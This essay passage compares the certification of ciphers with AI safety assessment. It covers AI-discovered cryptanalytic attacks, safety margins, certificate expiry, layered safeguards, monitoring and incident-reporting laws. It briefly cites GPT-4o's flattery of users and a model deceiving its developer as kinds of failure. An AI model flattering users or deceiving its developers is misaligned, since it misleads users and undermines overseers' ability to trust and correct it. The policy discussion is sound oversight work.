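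The most important target so far is the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack on it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, finds that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, which makes it vastly worse than earlier attacks. The attack matters because the number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than expected when the schemes are scaled up in a certain way, and because others will probably improve it.

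Matthew Green, a cryptographer who reviewed the July results, was most concerned that the HAWK attack needed no new mathematics. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, Green (2026) writes that the attack extends well-known tools and applies them more thoroughly than anyone had before. MISTY1's evaluators missed an attack of the same kind. AI search therefore looks most useful for finding attacks that use known methods people have underestimated. There is less evidence that it can invent a new family of attacks.

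Aumasson doubts that it will, at least for established symmetric ciphers, which use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. He argues that designers have removed the mathematical structure an attacker could exploit, that people have already searched extensively for attacks, and that nearly all attacks on such ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis. Green also thinks these ciphers are robust, because they are too messy for extra intelligence alone to untangle.

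Their case is strong for AES, which has survived decades of attack and now a determined search by AI. But Aumasson defines differential cryptanalysis so broadly that it includes integral attacks. By that definition, Todo's integral attack on MISTY1 was differential cryptanalysis, even though the cipher had proven resistance to differential cryptanalysis. MISTY1 was therefore broken without a new class of attack, so the absence of new classes would not be much comfort to the user of a less-studied cipher.

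### Margins and limits on use

A safety margin works even when nobody has named the attack it protects against. Each of the four ciphers in the table with a fixed number of rounds kept several spare rounds. The attack on LEA became practical, but it still falls 11 rounds short of the full cipher. AES has three spare rounds, as it did in 2003.

Some ciphers have a smaller security margin. Fluri and colleagues list a theoretical attack on 29 of the 31 rounds of PRESENT-80, an international standard for small devices. The attack needs 2^63.93 blocks of data, or about 95% of the codebook. Todo's attack on MISTY1 also needs most of the codebook. A limit on how much data each key encrypts, such as CRYPTREC's, protects users against both attacks, and would also stop an unpublished attack that needs as much data.

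Margins reduce efficiency, so designers keep them small. Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its security but reduce the efficiency that was its main attraction. A margin also protects only against attacks that it makes harder. One of the programming errors that MiniMax found, a single missing character in a signature scheme's checking code, would have let anyone forge signatures even with larger keys.

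CIRG recommends other protections that don't depend on knowing the attack. Users should choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can replace a scheme quickly. Developers of AI models can do much the same by combining safeguards that would fail for different reasons, releasing a model to a few users first, and keeping the ability to withdraw it. Two filters trained on the same examples, like two ciphers based on the same mathematics, are likely to fail against the same attacks, so the second adds little protection.

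AI developers can also watch for signs of misbehavior, which a model often leaves. Users of ciphers mostly lack this protection, because an eavesdropper who decrypts stored messages leaves no trace. General monitoring exposed the July incident at UK AISI, and user feedback exposed GPT-4o's flattery, without a test for either failure. Because such monitoring detects failures only after they happen, it suits harms that build up slowly or are reversible.

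### Should certificates expire sooner?

A system's survival over time can be weak evidence of its security, although evaluators often rely on it. Two years of expert review of HAWK missed something that 60 hours of AI work found. The strength of the evidence depends on how much searching the system has survived, and with which tools. If searching becomes ten times as fast, one year of it could cover as much as the ten years behind an existing certificate, which could then be out of date.

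One simple rule would be to renew a certificate once people have spent as much effort searching for attacks since it was issued as they had before. By then, half of what people know about the system would be newer than the certificate. To apply the rule, evaluators would need records of unsuccessful searches, which researchers seldom publish. CIRG asks AI companies for such records, covering what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

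Those records would let some certificates stay valid for longer. Anthropic found no improvement in non-quantum attacks on the main lattice schemes, or in quantum attacks on those that use unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure. So although faster discovery of attacks is a good reason to review certificates sooner, a system that passes a harder search should receive a stronger certificate.

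A new attack method should also trigger a review, even before the expiry date. A fixed expiry date would have come too late for Bar-On's improved attack, which made part of CRYPTREC's first notice about MISTY1 out of date within two weeks. For AI models, a new version, a new tool or a new way of drawing out abilities should prompt a review too, because each can mean that an old test result understates what the model can do.

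The obstacle is checking new findings. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Meta had one model look for errors in another's findings, and the second model's check overturned four claims. According to 凤凰网科技, the first round of independent review then misjudged a correct result, and two later rounds corrected the mistake. Green calls verification the new bottleneck. If certificates expire faster than people can check new findings, reviewers will either fall behind or approve renewals without much thought. They could start with attacks that come as working code, since anyone can run the code and see whether it finds the key.

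Reviewers also need to hear about failures. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. These deadlines are much shorter than the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports, so an incident could prompt a new assessment well before the next report is due.

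But the duty to report also covers only listed kinds of incident. SB 53 defines a critical incident mainly as one of the following: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model; harm from one of the law's catastrophic risks; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. The flattering version of GPT-4o would not have qualified. UK AISI's July incident probably wouldn't have either, because it happened during an evaluation and caused no known harm. Adding a category for serious behaviour that the developer did not expect would cover failures like these before anyone has named them.
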